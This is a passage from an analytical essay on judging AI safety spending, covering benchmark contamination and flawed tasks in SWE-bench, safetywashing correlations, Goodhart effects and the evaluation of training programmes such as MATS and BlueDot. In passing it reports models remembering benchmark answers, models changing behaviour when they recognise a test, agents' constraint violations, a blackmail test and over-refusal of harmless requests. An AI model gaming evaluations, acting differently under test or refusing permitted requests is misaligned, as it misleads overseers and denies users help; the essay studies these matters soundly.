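Some models also seem to have solved problems by remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. One required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's chain of thought shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. Evaluators call this contamination, meaning that the problems, their answers or closely related text were in the training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.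 OpenAI had warned at the benchmark's launch in 2024 that contamination was likely because the projects are public.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this exposure added, and it isn't a neutral judge because it competes on these scores. But Epoch AI, drawing on its own review, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

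### The replacement

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731), and engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

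A model that scores 80.3 per cent has passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones even if it solved every sound one. On the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Broken tasks can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it, and the two effects may not cancel out.

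The label "complicated" fits poorly here, because OpenAI described unfair tests and vague problem descriptions in 2024, yet two years later found both in a benchmark designed to improve on SWE-bench Verified. The two audits chose problems in different ways, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but the newer benchmark clearly wasn't cleaner.

Even so, the history suggests that the screening worked where people paid for it. Developers objected to 68 per cent of the original items, and OpenAI's later audit found faults in 16 per cent of those that survived, although it examined only the hard ones. SWE-bench Pro drew its tasks automatically from the history of software projects, a source already known to produce these faults. Builders can know how to prevent a fault and still leave it in because checking is expensive. AI agents may now make checking cheaper, as in the July audit, although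 they found low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass, in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, while engineers found them in 9.4 per cent.

### Whether a safety score measures safety

Fixing a bug is fairly easy to define. Safety benchmarks have an additional problem, because people disagree about what words such as "harmless" or "honest" mean. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is how far a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure.

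In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0 per cent reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results. These judgements are imprecise, since agreement beyond chance between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

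*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reduced safety to a pass or a fail. On such a benchmark, a model that gives one dangerous answer scores the same as a model that gives one mildly offensive answer.

The best-known criticism is older. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety scores simply rise as models become more capable. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated one capabilities score for each model:

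capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, put on a common scale, and each w is that test's weight. The researchers chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total on which the models differ most. This total accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 tests.

They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

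| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to evade a model's rules | −0.31 |
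| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They suggested that tests of moral knowledge correlate more closely with capability than tests of how a model tends to behave, but warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

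The correlation helps an impact evaluator judge what would have happened without the safety work. If truthfulness scores rise whenever companies build larger models, they would probably have risen anyway, and a team that points to the rise cannot claim much credit for it. A high correlation is also a reason to doubt that the models became more truthful at all, but a weaker one.

A strongly negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. Developers can't raise the score on the weapons benchmark just by making a model more capable, which is why Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing. But with a correlation of −0.88, an ordinary model's score mostly shows how capable it is. The benchmark is more useful for comparing a model before and after an attempt to remove its dangerous knowledge.

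The correlations are also less precise than they look. With 26 models, a measured value of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.7. That range treats the models as independent, and it is probably too narrow because many of them came from the same few families.

### What later studies found

Later evidence supports part of the 2024 analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single dimension explained 79.4 per cent of the variation in newer models' scores on capability benchmarks. A general capabilities score therefore remains a reasonable summary.

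Safety has proved harder to summarise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker performers. One dimension explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models. Three dimensions, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so no single "safety" score could represent both.

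How closely a safety score tracks capability can depend on the scoring method and the models included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation between R-Judge scores and a standard test of knowledge was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to spotting safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only safe ones. For the first nine models, the correlation using only safe records had been 0.85.

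They also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The figures in *Safetywashing* are therefore best read as describing chat models available in 2024, and researchers need to repeat the measurement for new models.

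Benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they test different behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and argued that contradictory conclusions should be expected at present. It classed 24 of them as measuring only safety. An agent too weak to do anything could do well on such a benchmark. On AgentHarm, a harmful attempt that fails counts as safe, and one of the least capable of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest.

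More capable models don't reliably behave better, either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared newer and older models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct became less common in five families and more common in four, with the clearest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9).

Some of the 2024 critics tried to build a better benchmark. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy, because a model can be wrong without lying, or know the truth and state something else under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The benchmark's design is good evidence that lessons from building one benchmark carry over to the next, whatever developers later do with the scores.

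### Which scores developers report

SWE-bench succeeded at the reporting stage. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, on his programming weblog, Willison (2026) called it one of the benchmarks that AI companies love to list when they release a model. He welcomed a new run by the benchmark's own team because the results didn't come from the companies. SWE-bench Pro was also used outside the companies. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains how the Center for AI Safety ran it for a public dashboard, after checking its set-up by reproducing the reported results for GPT-5.4.

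An evaluator can trace adoption through release documents, and catalogues now make this easier. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, lists 35 developers and the number of models and benchmarks for which each has reported results.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows why counting mentions isn't enough. Its questions come in two versions. The ambiguous version leaves out the information needed to answer, so a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version supplies that information, so it mainly tests reading, and BBQ's creators presented it only as a comparison. *Safetywashing* reports correlations with capability of −0.37 for the ambiguous version and 0.77 for the disambiguated version. According to the paper, Google DeepMind nevertheless used results on the disambiguated version as a safety metric.

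A funder who counted developers that cite BBQ would record this as a success, although DeepMind had reported the half that is less informative about bias. Tracing has to establish which score a company used and what it decided as a result, and the second is much harder to establish. OpenAI says benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, but in its accounts of the two coding benchmarks it does not name a release that it delayed or changed because of a score.

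### Scores as targets

Once a score matters to developers, they have reason to raise it by any available means, including several that do nothing for safety. A measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, because benchmark items spread across the internet. They also describe a slower form of contamination. If researchers keep the training methods that raise a popular benchmark's scores and drop the others, their methods gradually come to suit that benchmark, even if no model ever sees an item. Keeping the items secret prevents the first problem but only reduces the second, since a developer who learns each new score can still use it to choose methods.

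Developers can also raise one safety score by making a model worse in some other way. In the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and its developer makes it more cautious. It now refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests instead of 90, but also refuses an extra 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Its safety score rises by five points because it refuses one more harmful request, but it also refuses 49 more harmless ones.

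The scoring rule may reward a model for no judgement at all. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge, p is 0.527, so this program would score 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini, one of the best models at recognising safe records, scored only 0.702.

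Instructions from a benchmark's creators are a weak defence, because later researchers may not follow them. Ren and colleagues give the example of image-recognition research, where early papers proposed robustness measures that accounted for general ability but later papers moved away from them. A specific target can mislead even the developer that designed the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero on Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, could have misled Anthropic.

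### What to study at each stage

| Stage | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Writing and checking items | Audits by independent reviewers, including items that models pass; new items of the same kind |
| Getting developers to report scores | Release documents, and records of which decisions relied on which score |
| Using the scores as a target | Repeated study of what developers change, with hidden items and tests of neighbouring behaviour |
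| Making systems in use safer | Comparison of scores with misconduct in real conversations, over several releases |

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items hidden from the start. A builder could also choose the hidden items at random. Suppose a team writes 500 items, publishes a random 250 and keeps the rest secret. Two years later, a new model solves 80 per cent of the public items and 70 per cent of the hidden ones. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times, so the team could conclude that publication had inflated the score. With so few items, a gap of five points would not be convincing. This is a randomised trial on items instead of patients. It estimates how publication affected the score, but doesn't show whether the benchmark improved safety.

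A model may also recognise the benchmark and change its behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be especially cautious on some items, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They caught at least 80 per cent of these cases, using a threshold that would wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary models. A model that became equally cautious on every item would look normal, so an auditor would need its earlier results to detect the change.

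Interviews can help explain how people use scores, if researchers repeat them as incentives change. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. They thought their benchmarks were less useful for evaluating deployed systems than they had intended. They had trouble getting people to agree on ratings and were unsure how to make results apply outside the test. Five builders are too few to show how common these views are, and an impact evaluator would also want to hear from the companies that use the scores.

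The counterfactual is hardest to establish at the last stage. AI companies sell coding tools, so they would have improved their models' coding even without SWE-bench. Nobody can therefore credit the benchmark with the rise from 33 to 81 per cent. A benchmark may matter more for a failure that customers rarely notice, because companies would have less reason to work on it without one.

A funder could test this by paying for benchmarks of eight comparable failures, publishing four chosen at random and keeping four private. After two years, independent testers would run new models on fresh items for all eight. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, so if publishing had no effect, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that models improved more on all four published failures than on any of the private ones. A less clear result would be hard to interpret with so few benchmarks, and work on one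 failure might also reduce another. The funder would also have to withhold four possibly useful tests from developers for two years.

### Whether the work is merely complicated

Bean and colleagues offer builders a checklist, and OpenAI's audits lead to similar advice: defining the target, checking the items, hiding some of them and reporting uncertainty. This advice assumes that building a benchmark is a craft and that better craft will produce better results. Much of the evidence supports this assumption as far as construction is concerned. Reviewers can find faulty tests, statisticians can show that a scoring rule rewards always raising an alarm, and MASK separates honesty from accuracy, which earlier benchmarks had confused.

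The argument that building a benchmark is a complex problem rests on what happens after it is built. OpenAI favoured SWE-bench Verified for 18 months and its successor for about five. Flawless items would have lasted longer, but they would still have leaked, and developers would still have chosen methods that raised the score. Wide reporting makes this worse because it gives developers more reason to game the benchmark.

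Yet part of this loop is predictable. OpenAI foresaw contamination in 2024, just as entomologists foresaw that blackflies would become resistant to insecticide. Builders can rotate the test items, as the river blindness programme rotated its chemicals. Contamination is therefore closer to a complicated problem than the stage as a whole is, provided that somebody pays for new items.

Nobody has a comparable remedy for the choices companies make in response to a score. One company may fix the underlying behaviour, another may make its model refuse more, and a third may report a different benchmark. A benchmark's use can also change altogether. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was created in the hope that it would help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found that it tracked general capability, and Wang and colleagues used it as a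 measure of knowledge. Rogers would call this change of use an emergent outcome, which no audit of the questions could have revealed.

A grant that ends when the benchmark is published would therefore pay only for the part builders understand best. Reserving money for new items and for a study of developers two or three years later would cost more, but without that study the funder would not learn whether the benchmark had made any system safer.

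## Building the field of alignment research

Some of the money for alignment work goes to enlarging or improving the research community itself, through courses, fellowships, student groups, prizes and grants. The results chain for this field-building is:

money → training → skills → research jobs → more alignment research → safer AI systems

Researchers who train a failure out of a model can compare the result with a copy they left unchanged. Evaluators of field-building can't observe what a student would have done without a course, so they have mostly relied on estimates built from assumptions and on records of what former participants did next.

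### The price of a research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the most explicit version of this chain, a set of cost-effectiveness models that measure each programme in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours) done now by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

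For one participant, the calculation is:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × v(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

The value of the person's job relative to a research scientist's (s) and their ability (a) stay fixed over a career. The terms that vary with the year (t) are the share of full-time hours spent on research (h), the relevance of the topic (v), productivity relative to the person's peak (p), a discount for research done later (d) and the chance that the person still works in AI (k). The Center calculates the difference between the totals with and without the programme, multiplies it by the number of participants and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

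Its introductory example is a made-up programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work from year 2 to year 60. The programme would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student is then worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs and all ten are worth 11.6, so the programme yields 58 QARYs per million dollars.

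For real programmes, the Center replaced these simple assumptions one group at a time. One of these programmes had a budget of $50,000 and paid stipends to undergraduates doing research on machine-learning safety.

| Assumptions added | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The number of students the budget supports | 28 | 560 |
| Chances of entering a PhD and getting each kind of job, and the value of those jobs | 130 | 2,600 |
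| Students' ability and the relevance of their topics | 900 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and the discount for later research | 17 | 340 |

The first row implies about 24 students at 1.16 QARYs each, who would cost some $2,000 apiece. The second row multiplies the benefit by almost five, partly because a professor counts as ten research scientists in the model, while an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. The third row multiplies the benefit by seven, and the last divides it by more than 50.

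The same method gave 4.7 QARYs per million dollars for the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high-school students. It gave 19 for a summer course, 140 for a student group at a leading university, and 170 for paying an unusually able scientist to work on a relevant topic for a year. For a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference, it gave 29,000.

### What carries the result

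The social event's score of 150 QARYs depends on the Center's expectation that attending would very slightly shift many researchers' choice of topic for many years. The small shift adds up to that total because a large share of the guests were professors. The Center did not measure the shift, and if it were zero, the event's score would also be zero.

The estimates depend more on relevance than on any other input. The Center rated research on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and gave some other topics no value. It estimated the impact of a prize for detecting trojans at 26 QARYs, and that of a hypothetical, cheaper prize on a topic rated 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness at 490. The Center acknowledges that two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold.

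Next, the discount rate makes research done a year from now count for 20 per cent less than research done today. This alone would reduce the 58 working years in the introductory example to 2.9. At that rate, a year of research eight years away, when a current undergraduate might finish a PhD, is worth about a sixth of a year now. Someone who thinks the most useful work has to wait for more advanced models might instead value each later year 20 per cent more. They would value the same research at 4.3 times a year's work today, which is 26 times the Center's figure.

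The Center applies the discount because young subfields tend to grow exponentially, as early researchers draw in others. It suggests that if work on understanding the inner mechanisms of models had begun a year earlier, that subfield might have 20 per cent more researchers. The discount therefore represents a feedback loop as a fixed percentage in an otherwise linear causal chain. The percentage is the same whether a programme trains future teachers or people who work alone, and it doesn't fall as the field matures.

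The rankings are more robust than the totals. Changing the discount rate usually did not change the order of the student programmes, and neither did most changes to costs and job prospects. But the Center describes most of its inputs as first guesses, and it had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers.

Nobody seems to have published a later version of the models, or another model of the same scope. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, makes its own assessments and keeps most of them private. Since then, programmes have mainly published evidence about the middle of the chain (who took part and where they work now).

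### What the alumni did

In 2022 BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, received 450 applications for a course on AI alignment and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of about £440 each. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, one of the clearer published records, compares participants' work before the course with their work two years later. Staff looked at application forms, online profiles and personal websites, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They judged that 18 participants were working on AI safety at the start and that 123, or 36 per cent, were doing so more or less full-time by 2024.

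Staff then divided the 105 new entrants according to their original applications. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them there sooner or better prepared. The other 20 had expressed no such interest. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course, although in its conclusion it applies this claim to all 20.

The sorting is sensible because the two groups represent different benefits. If the 85 each started six months earlier than they otherwise would have, and the 20 each stay for ten years, the first group contributes about 43 extra years of work and the second 200. Counting all 105 as equal successes would put the cost at about £1,400 per new researcher, compared with £7,500 if only the 20 are counted.

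Neither figure has a comparison group. BlueDot compared participants with their own past, as the Michigan hospitals did, and did not give a response rate for its survey. The field was growing quickly over those two years, which included the release of ChatGPT, so some participants would have moved into it anyway. Their stated plans are weak evidence of who would have done so, since a student with no career plan in January 2022 might have made one in 2023.

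BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who received no offer in the same way as the 342 who did. If 15 per cent of them had since entered the field, compared with 31 per cent of those offered places, the difference would be 16 percentage points, or about 55 of the 342 people. Even that would probably overstate the course's effect, because BlueDot presumably offered places to the more promising applicants.

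MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for about three months. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that it had supported 446 fellows and that about 80 per cent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. A 2025 alumni survey drew 123 responses. MATS warns that the responses were voluntary, lean towards engaged and successful alumni, and are best read as an upper limit on its impact.

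Missing answers can make survey results very uncertain. If 123 of 446 alumni reply and 111 of those work in the field, the true share could be anywhere from 25 to 97 per cent, depending on what the others do. Looking people up online narrows the range, but somebody still has to decide what counts as working in AI safety. MATS reported that, of the 36 fellows who continued from its main programme into its spring 2024 research extension, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were pursuing a PhD, 6 per cent had joined technical safety organisations, and 17 per cent had not found employment. Independent research can be valuable, but continuing it may depend on getting another grant.

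The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills add to what the field can do. A stronger CV or a reference may mainly help one good candidate get a job ahead of another, though it also helps employers find suitable people faster.

Arb Research, a consultancy, relied less on participants' own accounts in an assessment commissioned by AI Safety Camp, which organises part-time research projects. It traced the careers of 101 people from three camps and identified those who had become more involved in safety research. Tracing careers independently deals with missing answers and flattering self-descriptions, but Arb Research still had to judge whether each person would have succeeded without the camp.

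In the online discussion of Arb Research's assessment, a reader converted its results into QARYs. The reader started with 333 research years per million dollars, assumed that half the entrants become scientists, ignored the engineers and discounted ten years of work at 20 per cent a year, which left about 75. A three-year delay before each person started would halve that figure. The exercise shows that the Center's unit is easy to reuse and that the final number depends little on the 101 careers.

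MATS accepts much of this criticism. *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement it published in September, describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The advertisement sets counterfactual impact, rather than raw counts of outcomes, as the standard for the person hired.

### Applicants who just missed

Comparing applicants just above the admission line with those just below it is better than comparing all participants with all rejected applicants, which would mostly show that the programme chose well. Applicants near the line should be much more alike. Economists call the comparison near the line a regression discontinuity design and often use it to study schools and universities that admit by exam score. They plot a later outcome against the score and look for a jump at the line. Ability should rise smoothly across the line, so a jump is evidence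 that admission caused it.

None of the main training programmes appears to have published such a study, although they hold most of the data. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 600 reached the final stage. It made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

MATS, however, has no single cutoff, because mentors are grouped into research streams and each ranks their own applicants. An evaluator would have to measure each person's distance from the last offer in their stream, then combine the streams. Some people on the waiting list also get a place when others decline. To avoid dropping them or counting them as failures, the evaluator could group everyone by whether they received one of the first offers, then adjust for how many people on each side of the cutoff took part.

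The ranking of applicants near the admission cutoff is probably imprecise. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only 8, 26 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. These figures probably understate how informative applications are, since mentors rated only the applicants who were admitted and their ratings are noisy. They still suggest that the last person admitted and the first person left out are often interchangeable.

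Sample size is the main practical problem. Suppose half of the near-misses are working in the field after 18 months, and the fellowship would raise that to 70 per cent. An evaluator would need about 93 people on each side of the line for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and considerably more to allow for how ability varies within each side. If each cohort supplied 30 people close enough to the line on each side, that would take at least four cohorts. Several programmes could pool their data instead, but this would show only their average effect. Measuring how long each person takes to find a first research job would also help, because it gives more information than a yes or no and would show whether the fellowship gets people into jobs sooner.

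A programme could go further and draw lots among borderline applicants. MATS would need its mentors to agree, because they choose whom to supervise. A mentor who could not choose between two applicants for the last place might accept a random draw.

Either design would be a large improvement on asking alumni what they would have done, but it would estimate the fellowship's effect only at the admission cutoff. *Wanna Get Away?* (2018), a study of selective schools, explains that estimating the effect on applicants well above a cutoff requires stronger assumptions. That matters if a few exceptional fellows produce most of a programme's value. Those fellows may also be the most likely to succeed without help, so the benefit to them could be larger or smaller than the benefit at the cutoff. A funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places needs to know the effect at the cutoff, but that effect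 is less useful for deciding whether the fellowship should exist.

Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship. Comparing them with MATS participants would then show how much more MATS helps than the next-best programme, and a small difference could mean that both work well, as with the farmers who could buy fertiliser.

The study also would not show whether the field had gained anyone. If a laboratory with one vacancy hires a fellow instead of an equally good near-miss, the study counts a success for the fellowship, but the amount of research stays the same. The coached jobseekers competing for a fixed number of vacancies raised the same problem. Evaluators would have to ask hiring managers who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied. Suppose the fellow does 1.2 units of research a year and the runner-up would have done 1. The field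 gains 0.2 units a year, plus whatever research the runner-up does elsewhere.

### When researchers recruit researchers

A near-miss study follows individuals for a year or two, so it misses anyone they bring into the field later. Researchers bring people in by supervising students, starting reading groups, hiring assistants and persuading friends. Let r be the average number of new researchers each one brings in per round, counting only people who would not have joined otherwise. If the process starts with one researcher, the tenth round brings in r¹⁰ people.

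| r | People in the tenth round | Everyone from the first researcher to the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 18.5 |

A difference of 0.2 in r therefore changes the size of the tenth round sevenfold. As with the worms that cause river blindness, an r of one is the threshold between decline and growth. The total in the last column varies less, by a factor of 2.7, because the early rounds are similar in every case.

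No programme could measure r precisely enough to tell which row it is in. Suppose an evaluator followed 100 researchers through one round, found exactly 100 recruits and knew that none of them would have come anyway. If recruits arrive independently, the 95 per cent interval for r would still be about 0.8 to 1.2 because of chance alone. The tenth round could then contain anything from 0.11 to 6.2 people per initial researcher.

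Attribution adds a larger error. A newcomer may have taken a course, read a friend's paper and met a future supervisor at a conference. If the evaluator gives two researchers full credit for every newcomer, a true value of 0.55 newcomers per researcher looks like 1.1, and a shrinking process appears to be growing.

Growth above the threshold can't continue indefinitely, because mentors, jobs, money and interested people all run out. Suppose r is 1.1 until the field can absorb only 1.5 times the original number in each round. Recruitment reaches that limit in the fifth round, and the tenth round is then about four times as large as it would be with r at 0.9, instead of about seven times. If each round takes two years and research loses 20 per cent of its value for each year of delay, the first researcher and all later rounds are together worth 2.4 people at r = 0.9 and 3.4 at r = 1.1. A funder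 who accepts that discount has less reason to worry about the tenth round. However, the Center justifies the discount partly by recruitment, so a careful model would have to separate the two to avoid counting recruitment twice.

Saturation also makes early measurements misleading. The first fellows enter a field with unfilled posts and eager supervisors, so an r estimated from them will be too high for later ones. The limit can rise, though, because some fellows become mentors and others found organisations that create jobs.

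### Whether field-building is complex

In *Complex Systems for AI Safety* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that deep-learning models, and the organisations and research communities around them, are complex systems, which are hard to understand by studying their parts separately. They objected to judging safety work only by how it might directly prevent a disaster. Diffuse influences such as an organisation's safety culture can matter a great deal even when nobody can trace an avoided accident to a particular decision. They favoured supporting varied lines of research because nobody can reliably predict which will prove useful.

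Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave its modellers high-level guidance a year later. The models' stated omissions include interactions between programmes, threshold effects and diffuse effects, which Hendrycks and Woodside had considered important. His guidance was still consistent with that view, because a rough results chain can help a funder notice that a programme costs far too much per participant.

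Their argument explains why an evaluator may fail to trace an influence, but the evaluator may still be able to measure it. If a student group changes the culture of a department, more of its graduates should enter the field, even if none of them can say why. A funder could test this by choosing 20 of 40 suitable universities at random, paying for groups there and counting the graduates from all 40 who enter alignment research over the next three years. The count would include people whom group members had recruited within the university, so it would capture much of the loop without requiring an estimate of r. Suppose universities without groups send three graduates on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of about 2.2 per university, so it would probably find a large effect but could easily miss a modest one.

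The organisations that alumni have founded are better evidence of complexity. MATS says that around 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded start-ups. One of these is Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly. Its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Nobody running an early cohort could have included a company that tests other companies' models for deception in a results chain, so Apollo is an emergent outcome in Rogers's sense. Such outcomes also feed back into the programme, because new organisations employ later fellows and supply mentors.

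Much of the rest looks complicated rather than complex. Teaching someone to run experiments and write up the results takes expert supervision, but results are similar from one cohort to the next. MATS found that mentors' ratings of fellows averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, with between 25 and 35 per cent of fellows rated as high quality. Mentors may grade each cohort against their own expectations, which would hide differences between cohorts. Still, this record is relevant to Glouberman and Zimmerman's question about repeated success, and it gives no sign that the training has to be reinvented for each cohort.

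No published source seems to classify the parts of field-building as simple, complicated or complex, so the labels here are new. They are based on the same tests as the labels for training and benchmarks.

| Part | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training → skills | Complicated | It takes expert mentors and careful selection, but methods that work for one cohort mostly work for the next. |
| Skills → research jobs | Complicated | Applicants, programmes and employers all have to play their part, but evaluators can count the posts and see who fills them. |
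| Jobs → useful alignment research | Complex | Researchers choose new questions in response to results, and the value of their work depends on what others discover and what AI companies do. |
| Researchers → more researchers and organisations | Complex | Recruits bring in others, and founders create jobs that no programme planned. |

The second label is the least secure. It holds while the number of posts is roughly fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the programme. Once alumni start enough organisations to affect the number of posts, the second part depends on the fourth. An evaluator who studied only applicants and vacancies would miss that connection.

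The third part is also changing quickly. Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents can already find training methods for well-understood failures. If agents take over this work, a fellowship that teaches it may add less research even while its placement rate stays the same. A fellowship that teaches people to define new failures or check the agents' results may add more. Even the direction of a fellowship's effect can be uncertain, because some alumni join companies that are also building more capable systems, and funders disagree about whether such placements make AI safer.

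### What would count against a programme

| Part | Evidence to collect | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training → skills | Work samples from applicants on both sides of the line, marked by people who do not know which side each came from | A year later, near-misses do equally good work |
| Skills → research jobs | Job histories of the same applicants, and interviews with hiring managers about the runner-up | Near-misses find research jobs as often and as soon, or employers had equally good candidates |
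| Jobs → useful alignment research | Reviews after several years by outside experts, and interviews that trace who used the work | Other researchers and developers have not used alumni's work more than near-misses' |
| Researchers → more researchers and organisations | Random choice of universities or cities, and outcome harvesting for new organisations | Places with the programme send no more people into the field, and founders already had their plans and backers |

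Outcome harvesting suits the study of new organisations because they are rare and nobody can name them in advance. An evaluator would start with an organisation such as Apollo, find out when the founders met and who first offered them money, and look for evidence, including the founders' own account, that they could have started it without the programme. The evaluator should also look for organisations founded by applicants the programme narrowly rejected. Otherwise the evaluation would credit the programme with every success among people who were already likely to found an organisation.

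A disappointing result in one row does not mean that the whole programme failed. If applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship do as well as those who narrowly got in, the fellowship may still have helped its best fellows or led to useful organisations. Its staff should then have to show that directly. Otherwise, the staff of any programme could dismiss any bad result by citing a possible distant benefit.

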